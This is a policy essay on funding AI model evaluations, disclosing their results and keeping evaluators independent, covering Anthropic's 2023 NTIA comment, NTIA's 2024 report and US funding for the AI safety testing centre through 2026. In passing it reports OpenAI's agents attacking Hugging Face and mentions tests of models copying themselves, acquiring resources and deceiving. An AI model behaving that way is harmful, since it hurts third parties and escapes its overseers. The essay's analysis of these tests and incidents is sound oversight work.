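# Funding AI Model Evaluations, Disclosing Their Results and Responding to Dangerous Capabilities

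## Model evaluations and the 2023 request for comment

A model evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies that build AI models run these tests before and after release. Academic groups, non-profit organisations and government institutes also run them. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, who should have access to it and what protections it needs. They also matter for regulation, because regulators can't apply stricter rules to dangerous models than to harmless ones without some way of telling them apart.

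Governments that ask the public how to oversee advanced AI keep hearing the same three proposals: pay for better and more independent testing, make developers disclose the results, and impose stricter duties once a model crosses a risk threshold, meaning a set level of computing power, capability or estimated risk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made all three proposals to the US government in June 2023 in its response to a request for comment on AI accountability. Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, so it was proposing rules for itself and its competitors.

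### What an evaluation measures

A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester tries to get the most out of it, such as whether it can write working code or plan a cyberattack. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do by default, such as whether it relies on stereotypes when a question leaves room for them. A safeguard test measures how well refusals, misuse filters and other protections withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them.

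If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, testers can't conclude that it lacks the knowledge. They have to get around the refusal to find out. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* makes a related point about access. Models can often do new and complex tasks after fine-tuning, which is a little further training on examples of the task. An auditor who has only an ordinary customer's access and runs each test once will therefore miss part of what the model can do, including what a malicious user could bring out by fine-tuning it.

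Anthropic sorted the evaluations of 2023 into four kinds and admitted weaknesses in each.

In multiple-choice tests, researchers write questions with known answers and count how many the model gets right. One such test, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), covers subjects from mathematics to US history and law. The scores are easy to compare, but people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so a good score may not mean the model performs well in real use. Good questions also take a lot of work to write. Seven doctoral students and a professor put about two and a half person-years into the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests for social bias across nine attributes such as race and religion. When Anthropic wrote, the benchmark had no working public implementation, so each developer had to build its own.

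In a third-party audit, an independent organisation tests the model. Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) applies one set of measurements to many models so that outsiders can compare them. But models respond differently to the same phrasing. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 needed different styles of prompt, and a uniform test may understate the abilities of whichever model the standard prompt suits least. Anthropic had also worked since November 2022 with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to assess whether its models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. The auditors relied heavily on Anthropic's own staff, who knew best how to draw out the models' abilities, and the company conceded that this creates a conflict of interest.

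Other evaluations use human testers. In red teaming, a practice that comes from cybersecurity, testers attack a model before release to find out what they can make it do. If a red team fails to extract dangerous information, someone else may still succeed, a weakness familiar from security work. Anthropic also had crowdworkers choose which of several models was more helpful or more harmless, and converted their choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. The company was not sure that helpfulness and harmlessness were the best things to measure.

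A model can also be used to write or mark a test. Anthropic had used a language model to generate true-or-false statements that probe for traits such as a desire for power. Human checkers agreed 90 to 100 per cent of the time that the statements tested the intended traits, but the company still called such tests difficult to validate. When marking is automated, the marking model's errors affect the results. RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model will produce abusive language, relies on a classifier that often returns false positives and can flag non-toxic African American Vernacular English as toxic.

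These categories overlap, because third-party auditing describes who runs the test and the other three describe how it works. An outside auditor can use multiple choice, for example. Anthropic expected testers to use any of the four approaches, or a mixture, to evaluate dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The list still supports the claim on which the rest of the comment depends, that evaluation in 2023 was "an incomplete patchwork". The company warned that many people outside the AI labs mistakenly believed precise tests already existed for whatever policymakers cared about.

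### How a request for comment works

A US agency that wants to bind companies normally goes through rulemaking. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) explains that an agency may act only within the powers Congress has given it by statute. The agency publishes a proposed rule and generally takes comments for 30 to 60 days. It then publishes a final rule, in which it must respond to the major criticisms and explain why it did not choose the alternatives. It must base its decision on the whole record of comments, data and expert opinion, not on the number of comments for or against the rule.

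A request for comment carries few of these obligations. The National Transportation Safety Board's glossary, *Congressional and Regulatory Correspondence*, describes it as a way for agencies to get public input on systems, programmes and processes outside rulemaking. Agencies use a similar document, the request for information, to ask how to implement a law or whether to issue a new rule. Neither document imposes duties on companies or gives the agency new powers or a budget. The obligation to answer major criticisms applies to rulemaking, so an agency may read a proposal and do nothing more.

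Still, the early stage may be when outsiders have most influence. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue in *Democratizing Rule Development* that agencies generally most need information, and are most open to other courses of action, before they publish a proposed rule. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, took a similar view in *Early Input on Regulatory Alternatives* (2021). It recommended that agencies seek early input on proposals likely to attract significant attention, but only that they consider discussing, in any later proposed rule, the alternatives people had suggested and their reasons for rejecting them. Commenters at this stage have a good chance of being heard, but agencies don't have to respond to them.

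### The NTIA request of April 2023

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, is the president's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy. On 13 April 2023 it published its request for comment on AI accountability in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, and gave the public 60 days to respond. NTIA committed only to drawing on the responses, along with other public engagement, to write a report.

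The notice contained 34 questions, many with several parts. NTIA asked what audits and assessments are for, which ones already existed, when in an AI system's life they should take place, what records developers should keep, what the barriers were and what government should do about them. A few of the questions bear directly on the three proposals. Question 31 was about which activities the government should fund, and question 28 was about what audits cost and who should pay. Question 21 covered outside examiners' access to information, and question 23 covered how to communicate audit results. In question 1e, NTIA raised the possibility that accountability practices might have no meaningful impact without "legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds".

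Most of the notice covered more than frontier models. NTIA was interested in "trustworthy AI", which included safety, effectiveness, fairness, privacy, explanation to the people affected and the availability of human alternatives. It gave automated hiring tools as one example and asked about discrimination and misinformation. Dangerous capabilities were one concern among many, so commenters who cared mainly about them had to narrow the subject themselves.

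NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, and an employee read every one, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). Around 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves. About 175 came from organisations or from people writing in an institutional capacity, and of these roughly 48 per cent were from industry and its trade associations, 37 per cent from advocacy groups and 15 per cent from universities and other research bodies. Industry therefore sent roughly 84 comments, or about 6 per cent of the total. More than 90 per cent of the organisations mentioned data protection and privacy, which suggests that the typical comment was far from the subject of biological weapons.

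### The package Anthropic proposed

Anthropic's comment runs to 21 pages and confines itself to highly capable, general-purpose models. It groups its recommendations by subject. Read together, though, the central ones form a sequence in which each step makes the next one possible:

1. Governments increase funding for research into evaluations, especially for critical risks such as deception and autonomous action.
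2. Companies that deploy AI systems disclose their evaluation methods and results, though not necessarily to the public, so that researchers and policymakers can see where the tests fall short.
3. With better tests in hand, governments and researchers develop a risk threshold.
4. Governments require evaluations of all models against that threshold, and the duties depend on the result. A model below it goes ahead under existing safety standards, and one above it without sufficient safeguards does not.

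The reason given for this order is that a capability threshold is useless without a test that can detect the capability, and in Anthropic's view good tests did not yet exist. In the near term, Anthropic warned policymakers against static standards and preferred to treat testing as joint research between auditors and labs. In the longer term, it wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to set evaluation standards that companies would have to meet.

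The weak point is step 3. Anthropic did not say when the threshold should exist, who would declare it ready, or what should happen if the research did not converge. A government could adopt the first two steps and wait indefinitely for the science needed for the third, the only step that restrains anyone. Outside this sequence, Anthropic proposed that developers confidentially register large training runs with their home government before starting them, with a stopgap measure of computing power to decide which runs count. It also wanted mandatory red teaming by outsiders before release, but only once good external red teams existed, since nearly all the talent was inside the labs.

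Some of the recommendations served Anthropic's own interests and others went against them. Public money would pay for research that Anthropic was otherwise funding itself. Clearer antitrust guidance would make it legally safer to coordinate with rivals on safety, and Anthropic argued against placing all liability for harm on model developers. But registration, disclosure and compulsory outside testing would all have taken time and reduced its secrecy. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that the government should "require" registration of large training runs and develop "top-down" evaluation standards. *Charting a path to AI accountability*, the summary it posted for the public, replaces "require" with "establish" and omits "top-down". The substance is nearly the same, so the difference is probably a matter of tone.

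### What other commenters wanted

In *Responses to NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton argued that foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many other products) were too opaque for anyone to hold their makers to account, and that the opacity was getting worse. "We cannot govern what we cannot see", they wrote. They asked the federal government to invest in monitoring the supply chain around these models and in public evaluations of them, and to encourage research on guardrails for open-source models. Anthropic also asked for public money, but it would let companies keep evaluation results from the public where intellectual property or confidential information was at stake. The academics saw the lack of public knowledge, rather than immature science, as the main obstacle.

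*Our submission to the NTIA's AI accountability RFC*, from the smaller AI company Imbue, criticised the whole style of industry proposal. It called disclosure requirements a possible "decoy" because they give a sense of action but can be meaningless without consequences. Imbue wanted outside evaluation of systems above certain levels of capability or use, powers to shut down systems that break the rules, and a requirement that developers prove their systems safe before release. It opposed licensing and a new federal AI agency, at least for the time being, because it thought both would favour established companies over new entrants, of which Imbue was one. Its opposition to licensing is hard to reconcile with its demand for proof of safety, because somebody would have to judge that proof before release, which looks a good deal like licensing. Its objection to disclosure is stronger, and it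 applies to any government that stops at the second step of Anthropic's sequence.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy non-profit, asked for narrower rules that could start sooner. Its economist Samuel Hammond thought NTIA's definition of an AI system was so broad that it covered almost any software. *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy* (Hammond, 2023) proposed reserving the strictest measures for the most powerful systems, especially those that nobody had yet built, and leaving current ones mainly to existing law. Hammond argued that heavy regulation of existing products might push investment towards building more powerful and more dangerous models. For the few companies able to match or surpass GPT-4, he wanted a threshold based on computing cost, a duty to disclose their intention to train such a model, and external audits of both the model's alignment (whether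 it pursues the aims its developers intend) and the company's operational security. He thought the threshold was worth having even though he expected it to become obsolete.

The commenters agreed more than the tone of their comments suggests. All four wanted some form of evaluation beyond the developer's own, and Anthropic, Imbue and Hammond all wanted duties to depend on how capable a model is. Their main disagreement was about timing. Anthropic thought that binding thresholds had to wait for better tests. Hammond would accept a crude measure immediately, and Imbue held that processes have value only if enforcement is strong enough to change what companies do. Waiting for better tests makes sense if tests are weak mainly because the science is lacking, but duties should come first if tests are weak mainly because there is little demand for better ones when nobody has to pass them.

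### NTIA's report of March 2024

NTIA published its conclusions on 27 March 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) describes accountability as a chain in which information about a system makes independent evaluation possible, and evaluation then leads to consequences through liability, regulation and the market. This resembles Anthropic's sequence, except that the consequences come from several sources, some of which, such as courts and customers, operate without any official threshold.

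The report makes eight recommendations in three groups. Under guidance, agencies should work with outside parties on guidelines for audits and auditors, standard disclosures, and how liability rules apply to AI. Under support, the government should invest in people and tools for testing, and in research on evaluation methods. Under regulatory requirements, agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk models and systems "as needed", and the government should build capacity to deal with risks that cut across sectors. The government should also require federal contractors and grant recipients to follow sound AI practices.

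NTIA took up almost all of the first step in Anthropic's package. NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) urged Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up the month before, and to establish a National AI Research Resource that would give researchers computing power and data. NTIA also called for research into reliable ways to evaluate capabilities, limitations and safety. Its position on disclosure was milder than Anthropic's. It supported a standard baseline of documents such as model cards and system cards, and thought agencies could make progress on this without new legislation, but accepted that government might need to compel disclosure in specific sectors.

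NTIA and Anthropic differed on the threshold for new duties. NTIA listed dangerous capabilities among the things auditors would need standards for, but it did not propose a capability level at which new duties would begin. Its threshold was "high risk" to rights or safety, which agencies would judge from how people deploy and use a system, so a hiring tool of modest ability might qualify. Anthropic had proposed a register of large training runs, while NTIA proposed registers of high-risk deployments, harmful incidents and audits. NTIA did raise the possibility of review and certification before release for some models, but it did not say which.

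NTIA also took a compromise position on timing. It accepted that compulsory audits for every high-risk system might not yet be feasible because AI auditing was immature, and that requirements might have to be delayed. But it added that requirements would themselves help the auditing industry mature faster, which is close to the view that demand has to come before supply. NTIA offered no evidence for this from AI, and little existed in March 2024.

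The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of data and AI, objected the same day. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), the center's analyst Hodan Omaar said that policymakers should rely on voluntary frameworks, which adapt more easily to a fast-changing field, and that American businesses should hire AI developers and engineers instead of "auditors and lawyers". The complaint is somewhat overstated as a criticism of the NTIA report, since five of its eight recommendations concern guidance and support. The point about adaptability deserves more attention. Anthropic had made a similar point in warning against static standards, and a test written into law in 2023 might well have been out of date within a year. But the same flexibility would let a company loosen its commitments when they become expensive,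 and Omaar does not explain in the short statement what would prevent this.

### Later requests

The report was not binding, and federal bodies continued to request public comment. NTIA had published another request before the report appeared, this one on models whose weights are widely available. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. NTIA noted that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for a report on the subject.

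NIST has tended to ask for comments on drafts rather than publish lists of questions. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) was a preliminary draft released in December 2025, with comments due by the end of January. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and ways to limit the damage, focusing on systems that act as agents, and asked for comments by 18 December. By then the agency was writing "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".

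On 24 November 2026, NIST's testing centre CAISSI, the former AI Safety Institute, asked for comments on the initial public draft of Special Publication 2400-801. The notice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns tests of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

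## Public money for evaluation research

The argument for public money is mostly about building tests rather than running them. Running an existing test takes access to the model, some computing power and staff time. To build a new one, researchers have to decide which ability matters, write tasks that require it and find out how well human experts do on them. They then have to validate the test by checking that models with high scores have the ability and models with low scores lack it. When models become too capable for the test, researchers have to repeat much of this work.

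CAISSI, the US testing centre at NIST, runs evaluations and helps develop new tests. By May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test added in October, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems for governments and businesses, developed with the centre. A Senate bill from February 2026, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S.3952), would have the centre catalogue the tests that industry and universities already use and then check whether they work.

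### The argument for public funding

Anthropic's 2023 comment justified public funding in two sentences: rigorous evaluations are difficult and slow to develop, and more money, especially from government, could speed things up. A reader could accept both and still ask why taxpayers should pay. The fuller argument has four premises:

1. Good tests are costly to build.
2. Many people benefit from a test without having paid for it.
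3. Developers left to themselves will therefore build too few tests, or will favour the convenient ones.
4. Government has expertise and secret information that nobody else can put into a test.

Anthropic's example was BBQ, a test for social bias that took a team of eight six months. Anthropic put the work at about 2.5 person-years, a little over 60 per cent of the four that the team would have put in working full time. Anthropic gave no price, but $100,000 per person-year in pay, benefits and overheads is a reasonable guess for a team made up mostly of students. At that rate, BBQ would have cost about $250,000, and CAISSI's budget of about $10 million a year would pay for 40 such tests if the centre did nothing else. If experienced engineers had done the work at $400,000 per person-year, the test would have cost $1 million and the same budget would cover ten.

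A frontier developer or a large foundation could afford either price, so cost alone is a weak reason for public money. But BBQ is probably cheap for an evaluation, because students can write questions about stereotypes from public sources. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes scarce specialists and perhaps laboratory work. Language models can now draft test questions at little cost, but someone still has to check whether the questions measure the right thing. The main expense is building a large stock of tests and paying specialists to keep them valid as models improve.

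A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. A published test seems to be a good example. Nobody supplied a shared version of BBQ, so each developer wasted effort building its own copy.

Publishing a test can spoil it. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn to do well on those particular questions without gaining the wider ability. Scale therefore withheld DualChem's data. Such a test is useful only as long as someone trustworthy keeps it from the models being tested. I think this changes the argument for public funding more than it weakens it, because government is needed less to fund a shared resource and more to keep tests secure. But the public then benefits only through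 the results, and CAISSI stopped publishing its evaluation reports in 2026.

The evidence that developers underinvest in evaluation is mixed. They already spend heavily on testing. Anthropic called evaluation a core focus of its research and told NTIA that almost all red-teaming talent worked at private labs. But a company considers a test's value to itself, and a test that might delay its next product is worth more to everyone else than to the company.

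DualChem offers some support for the complaint about convenient tests. According to Scale, earlier chemistry benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, while DualChem contains realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dual-use, and how readily they answered did not match the balance of risk and benefit. The older tests would have missed this. But this is one case, from a company that sells tests, and it doesn't show that any developer deliberately avoided the harder questions.

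The developers want government to spend more. On its *Policy* page, Anthropic asks for "well-funded teams" inside NIST and sustained investment in evaluators. OpenAI has also asked policymakers for more money for CAISI, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). CAISI would test both companies' models. The companies would save some research costs, and a good result would reassure customers more if it came from a government laboratory than from the seller. The companies would also run a greater risk of an unwelcome finding.

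In June 2026 OpenAI argued in a blueprint for federal regulation that no company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, accepts that these assets are real but adds that testers also need access to models, frontier methods and the developers' own talent, "none of which the government currently holds".

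Khan's argument goes too far on access. NIST had reported a month earlier that developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, although they did so voluntarily and could presumably stop. Khan is more persuasive on methods, because researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI proposed that the centre develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring. The lack of agreed methods is a good reason to fund the research, but also a reason to worry about who carries it out. Khan warns that when a public body is free to rewrite its standards, whichever company knows the technology best can keep influencing them.

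The government also has preferences, and a funder's preferences affect which methods survive. DualChem is about chemistry because the government chose chemistry. In its budget slides, NIST justifies extra money for the centre by citing the need to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and dominate foreign competitors. A researcher who wanted to study deception in American models might reasonably wonder whether that budget would cover the project. The Associated Press also reported that a White House office had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that this would let politics alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hoped it would bring the centre more prominence and money. Having several funders with different interests would offer some protection, since one might fund a method that another disliked.

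### Ways of paying for new tests

NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) favours nearly every available instrument, listing research funding, prizes, datasets, computing power, education, government hiring and help with access to systems. NTIA called the order of priority an urgent question and left it to policymakers. The instruments differ in who chooses the work and who owns the output.

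| Instrument | Who chooses the projects | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Officials, within limits that ministers or Congress set | The state, which may publish them or keep them secret |
| Public research grants | Researchers propose and an agency selects | Usually the researchers or their university, with a licence for the government |
| Free computing access | Researchers propose and the programme allocates time | Usually the researchers |
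| Prizes | The sponsor sets the problem and entrants choose the method | Usually the entrants, unless they agree otherwise |
| Philanthropic programmes | The foundation | Whoever the grant agreement names |
| Industry-funded research grants | The fund's managers, on themes its backers can influence | Whoever the grant agreement names |

A government institute is the natural place for tests that depend on secrets. It can also use outside expertise, as CAISSI did with DualChem. That work took place under a cooperative research and development agreement, which allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff, facilities and equipment but not to pay its partner. The two sides negotiate rights to the results. Scale gained a public demonstration of its product, and Fenkell said it could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about. The arrangement is cheap for taxpayers,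 but it depends on companies that expect later business.

Grants suit projects on the scale of BBQ. In October 2024, the UK AI Security Institute opened a grant programme for research on systemic AI safety. It offered up to £200,000 per project, which is close to the lower estimate of BBQ's cost. In July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million from government, companies and charities. Both programmes also cover work other than building tests. University researchers with a grant can pursue questions that officials would not have thought of, but they rarely have access to unreleased models.

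Public money can also ease a shortage of computing power by giving researchers free computing time. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) argued that testing needs a great deal of computing power, and that the largest companies and some elite universities held most of it. The National AI Research Resource, which NTIA had urged Congress to establish, began as a pilot in 2024. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, reported that the House had passed $30 million in new funding for it, three times what CAISSI receives. The resource serves AI research of every kind, though, not only evaluation. Computing time helps most with models that anyone can download, because it doesn't give researchers access to weights that a developer keeps private.

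Prizes are attractive because the sponsor pays only for success. A draft House bill would require NIST to run at least one competition for benchmarks of how far AI can automate jobs, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Trahan. NIST could also award grants for designing and validating the benchmarks. To award a prize for the best test of a dangerous capability, judges need a way to recognise the best test, which is the problem the prize is meant to solve. Bounties for finding flaws, which NTIA also suggested, avoid this difficulty because someone who finds a flaw can usually demonstrate it.

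Foundations can support work that neither officials nor companies want to see. In 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals to build benchmarks for AI agents. But foundations can't supply classified information or compel access, and since only a few of them fund this field, a change of strategy at one can end a line of research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists in October 2023, with more than $10 million in initial funding from the companies and philanthropists. This one-time sum was about as large as one year of CAISSI's budget, and much of it came from companies whose models the resulting tests would examine.

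### What governments spend

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. That puts the UK institute's funding at roughly $80 million. Since the British economy is about an eighth the size of the American one, the UK institute receives around sixty times as much relative to national income.

In the United States, an authorisation states what a federal agency may do and often how much Congress intends to spend on it, and an appropriation then supplies the money. For fiscal year 2026, Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes instructions to provide "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million for the centre. President Trump signed the act on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American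 Strength* (2026).

Most proposals since then have been for more money. In an April letter, ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), House members asked Congress to exceed both sums. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) reports that the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million, by NIST's count, to $28.0 million. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The centre works with those laboratories, so it might lose some of their help even as its own funding grows.

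The largest figure comes from the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. It would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The centre could also charge fees to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to the auditors it licensed. The fees could not exceed its costs, and the director could spend them without a new vote in Congress. Because those costs include the centre's research, the developers could pay for research on how to test their own models. The fees would be compulsory and charged under a public rule, so they would give the developers less leverage than a grant they could withdraw.

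The $100 million would also fund work other than evaluation, because the draft gives the centre 27 duties, including listing priority occupations for training and studying how AI could help fight fraud. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still judged that the sum would comfortably cover forecast costs. Obernolte was less sure. When the House Science Committee considered a separate bill in June to authorise $20 million a year through 2032, he called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but he withdrew it and said nobody could yet know what the centre needed. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee then unanimously approved the bill at the lower figure.

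S.3952, a bill from two Republican and two Democratic senators, would establish the centre in law within NIST and give it 17 functions, including supporting red teaming and producing resources that help other agencies run their own tests. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices, and it would assess AI systems using public information or information that companies choose to provide. The bill also covers prize competitions and wider authority to hire technical experts.

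By early December 2026 Congress had not settled the centre's funding for the new fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills on 12 November. But the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that the government was still running on a stopgap measure due to expire on 11 December, and that spending levels had not been decided.

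### Staff and secure computing

Running a question-and-answer test costs far less than employing the people who build it. Scale put DualChem's 600 questions to about 30 models, producing about 18,000 answers. At an assumed ten cents per answer, running the models would cost $1,800. Tests in which an agent works for hours, or in which human volunteers try a task with and without a model, cost far more. Even so, a small institute is likely to run short of qualified staff before it runs short of money to run models.

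At the $400,000 a person-year assumed above, 15 experts would cost $6 million, or 60 per cent of CAISSI's annual budget. By law, NIST's director can appoint no more than 15 people under a special authority for critical technical experts, so extra money would not buy more of them on those terms. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would remove the limit and allow pay up to the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. Frontier developers can pay senior researchers several times as much. In June, Obernolte offered an amendment to the committee's bill to lift the cap, then withdrew it because the right number was not yet clear.

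Uncertainty about the centre's future is an obstacle to hiring, as is low pay. The director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would add to this uncertainty because its section on the centre would expire three years after enactment. Someone leaving a secure job at an AI company would have to accept that risk along with a lower salary.

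Even fewer organisations can do classified testing. If the questions contain secrets about weapons, testers can't send them to a developer's ordinary servers. They need staff with security clearances, and computers that are approved for secret material and powerful enough to run a frontier model. The developer must also agree to put its model on those computers. NIST's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, but Khan argues that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use the government's secrets do not yet exist in usable form. Renting more ordinary cloud computing would not help. The national laboratories have suitable expertise and machines, and the Obernolte-Trahan draft would open them to a joint testing programme, but they would have to be reimbursed unless the commerce secretary waived the charge.

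## Paying independent evaluators without making them dependent

The public learns little from a well-built test if the people who run it have reason to go easy on the developer. In early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House's AI task force to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the pledge is voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company will hire its own auditor, which is the quickest arrangement to set up but has caused trouble in other industries.

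### The parts of independence

Most definitions of independence are about money. In the framework for AI legislation that it published in June, Anthropic (2026) describes an independent evaluator as one with no financial interest in the developer, and adds that the individuals who do the review should be free of major conflicts of interest. But a developer can influence an evaluator in several ways, and closing off one of them may leave the others open:

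- Who pays? An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer may not survive losing it.
- Who selects? Even if a neutral body pays, a developer that can choose among evaluators can choose a lenient one.
- Who controls access? Nobody can test an unreleased model unless the developer allows it.
- Who may publish? A contract can let the developer delay or block the findings.
- Who employs the staff before and after? People may hesitate to criticise a company that they have just left or hope to join.

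An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still depend on them. Suppose a charity covers all of an evaluator's costs, but the evaluator needs a developer's permission to examine each new model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so outside assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access. The charity-funded evaluator could easily depend more on that developer than a commercial firm with 20 clients depends on any one of them.

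METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is a harder case. It says it takes no funding from frontier developers. In 2026 it investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that the inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. It is reasonable to count the credits as access rather than funding, because they don't pay salaries and Brundage and colleagues think auditors should receive enough computing power to do their work. But METR still depended on OpenAI's decision to provide them, since it would otherwise have had to raise the money or do a smaller inquiry. METR also did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so the model it used might share whatever flaw the investigators were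 looking for.

Personal ties are even harder to deal with. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the inquiry had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. Companies and safety officials replied that the field has always been small, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. They are probably right, so strict rules on personal ties would exclude many of the best evaluators.

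Staff on loan from the company under test are more clearly dependent on it, because the developer still pays them and will decide on their next promotion, however the evaluator is funded. They could explain how a system works, but they shouldn't choose the tests or write the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for people who have recently left a developer, who could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. Former employees can't always sell their shares quickly, because most frontier developers have been private companies.

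These cases suggest a broader definition, in which an evaluator is independent of a developer to the extent that the developer can't reward it for a welcome finding or punish it for an unwelcome one. Independence is then a matter of degree, and an evaluator can be independent of one developer but not another.

The definition does not guarantee fairness, however. Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. A rival doesn't need the developer's money, but it gains if the developer looks bad. Some critics also distrust METR because of its links to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI risk. No payment scheme would answer that objection, but using several evaluators with different outlooks might. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed this in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding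 Evaluators* (2026).

The signatories of that open letter wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the same access as its own highly privileged employees. They said no developer should own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. They also wanted funding to continue after an unflattering report. They did not ask developers to stop paying evaluators. Several signatories run evaluation organisations, which would gain work if companies accepted the letter's terms.

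### When the developer hires and pays

Usually, the developer picks an evaluator and negotiates the scope, the fee and the confidentiality terms. It then gives the evaluator access to the model, and the evaluator tests it and delivers a report. This arrangement requires no legislation, and the company that creates the risk pays for checking it.

An evaluator may go easy on a developer that will decide next year whether to hire it again, even if its fee is the same whatever it finds. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. A ban on selling other services to audit clients would have removed the consulting fees, but Andersen would still have wanted to keep Enron as an audit client.

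In another version of the problem, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping", companies look for the evaluators that will ask the least of them and give the most generous assessments. This can happen even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators sincerely disagree about how much evidence of safety is enough. If developers choose among them, the least demanding one wins most of the contracts, hires more staff and gains the most experience, while the strictest one may close. The public then hears mainly from the lenient evaluator.

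Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment directly addresses developers' shopping for favourable evaluators, because a reputation for leniency no longer brings in work. Ratings are a weaker remedy because an agency can judge the reasoning in a report but will find it harder to notice a test that the evaluator chose not to run.

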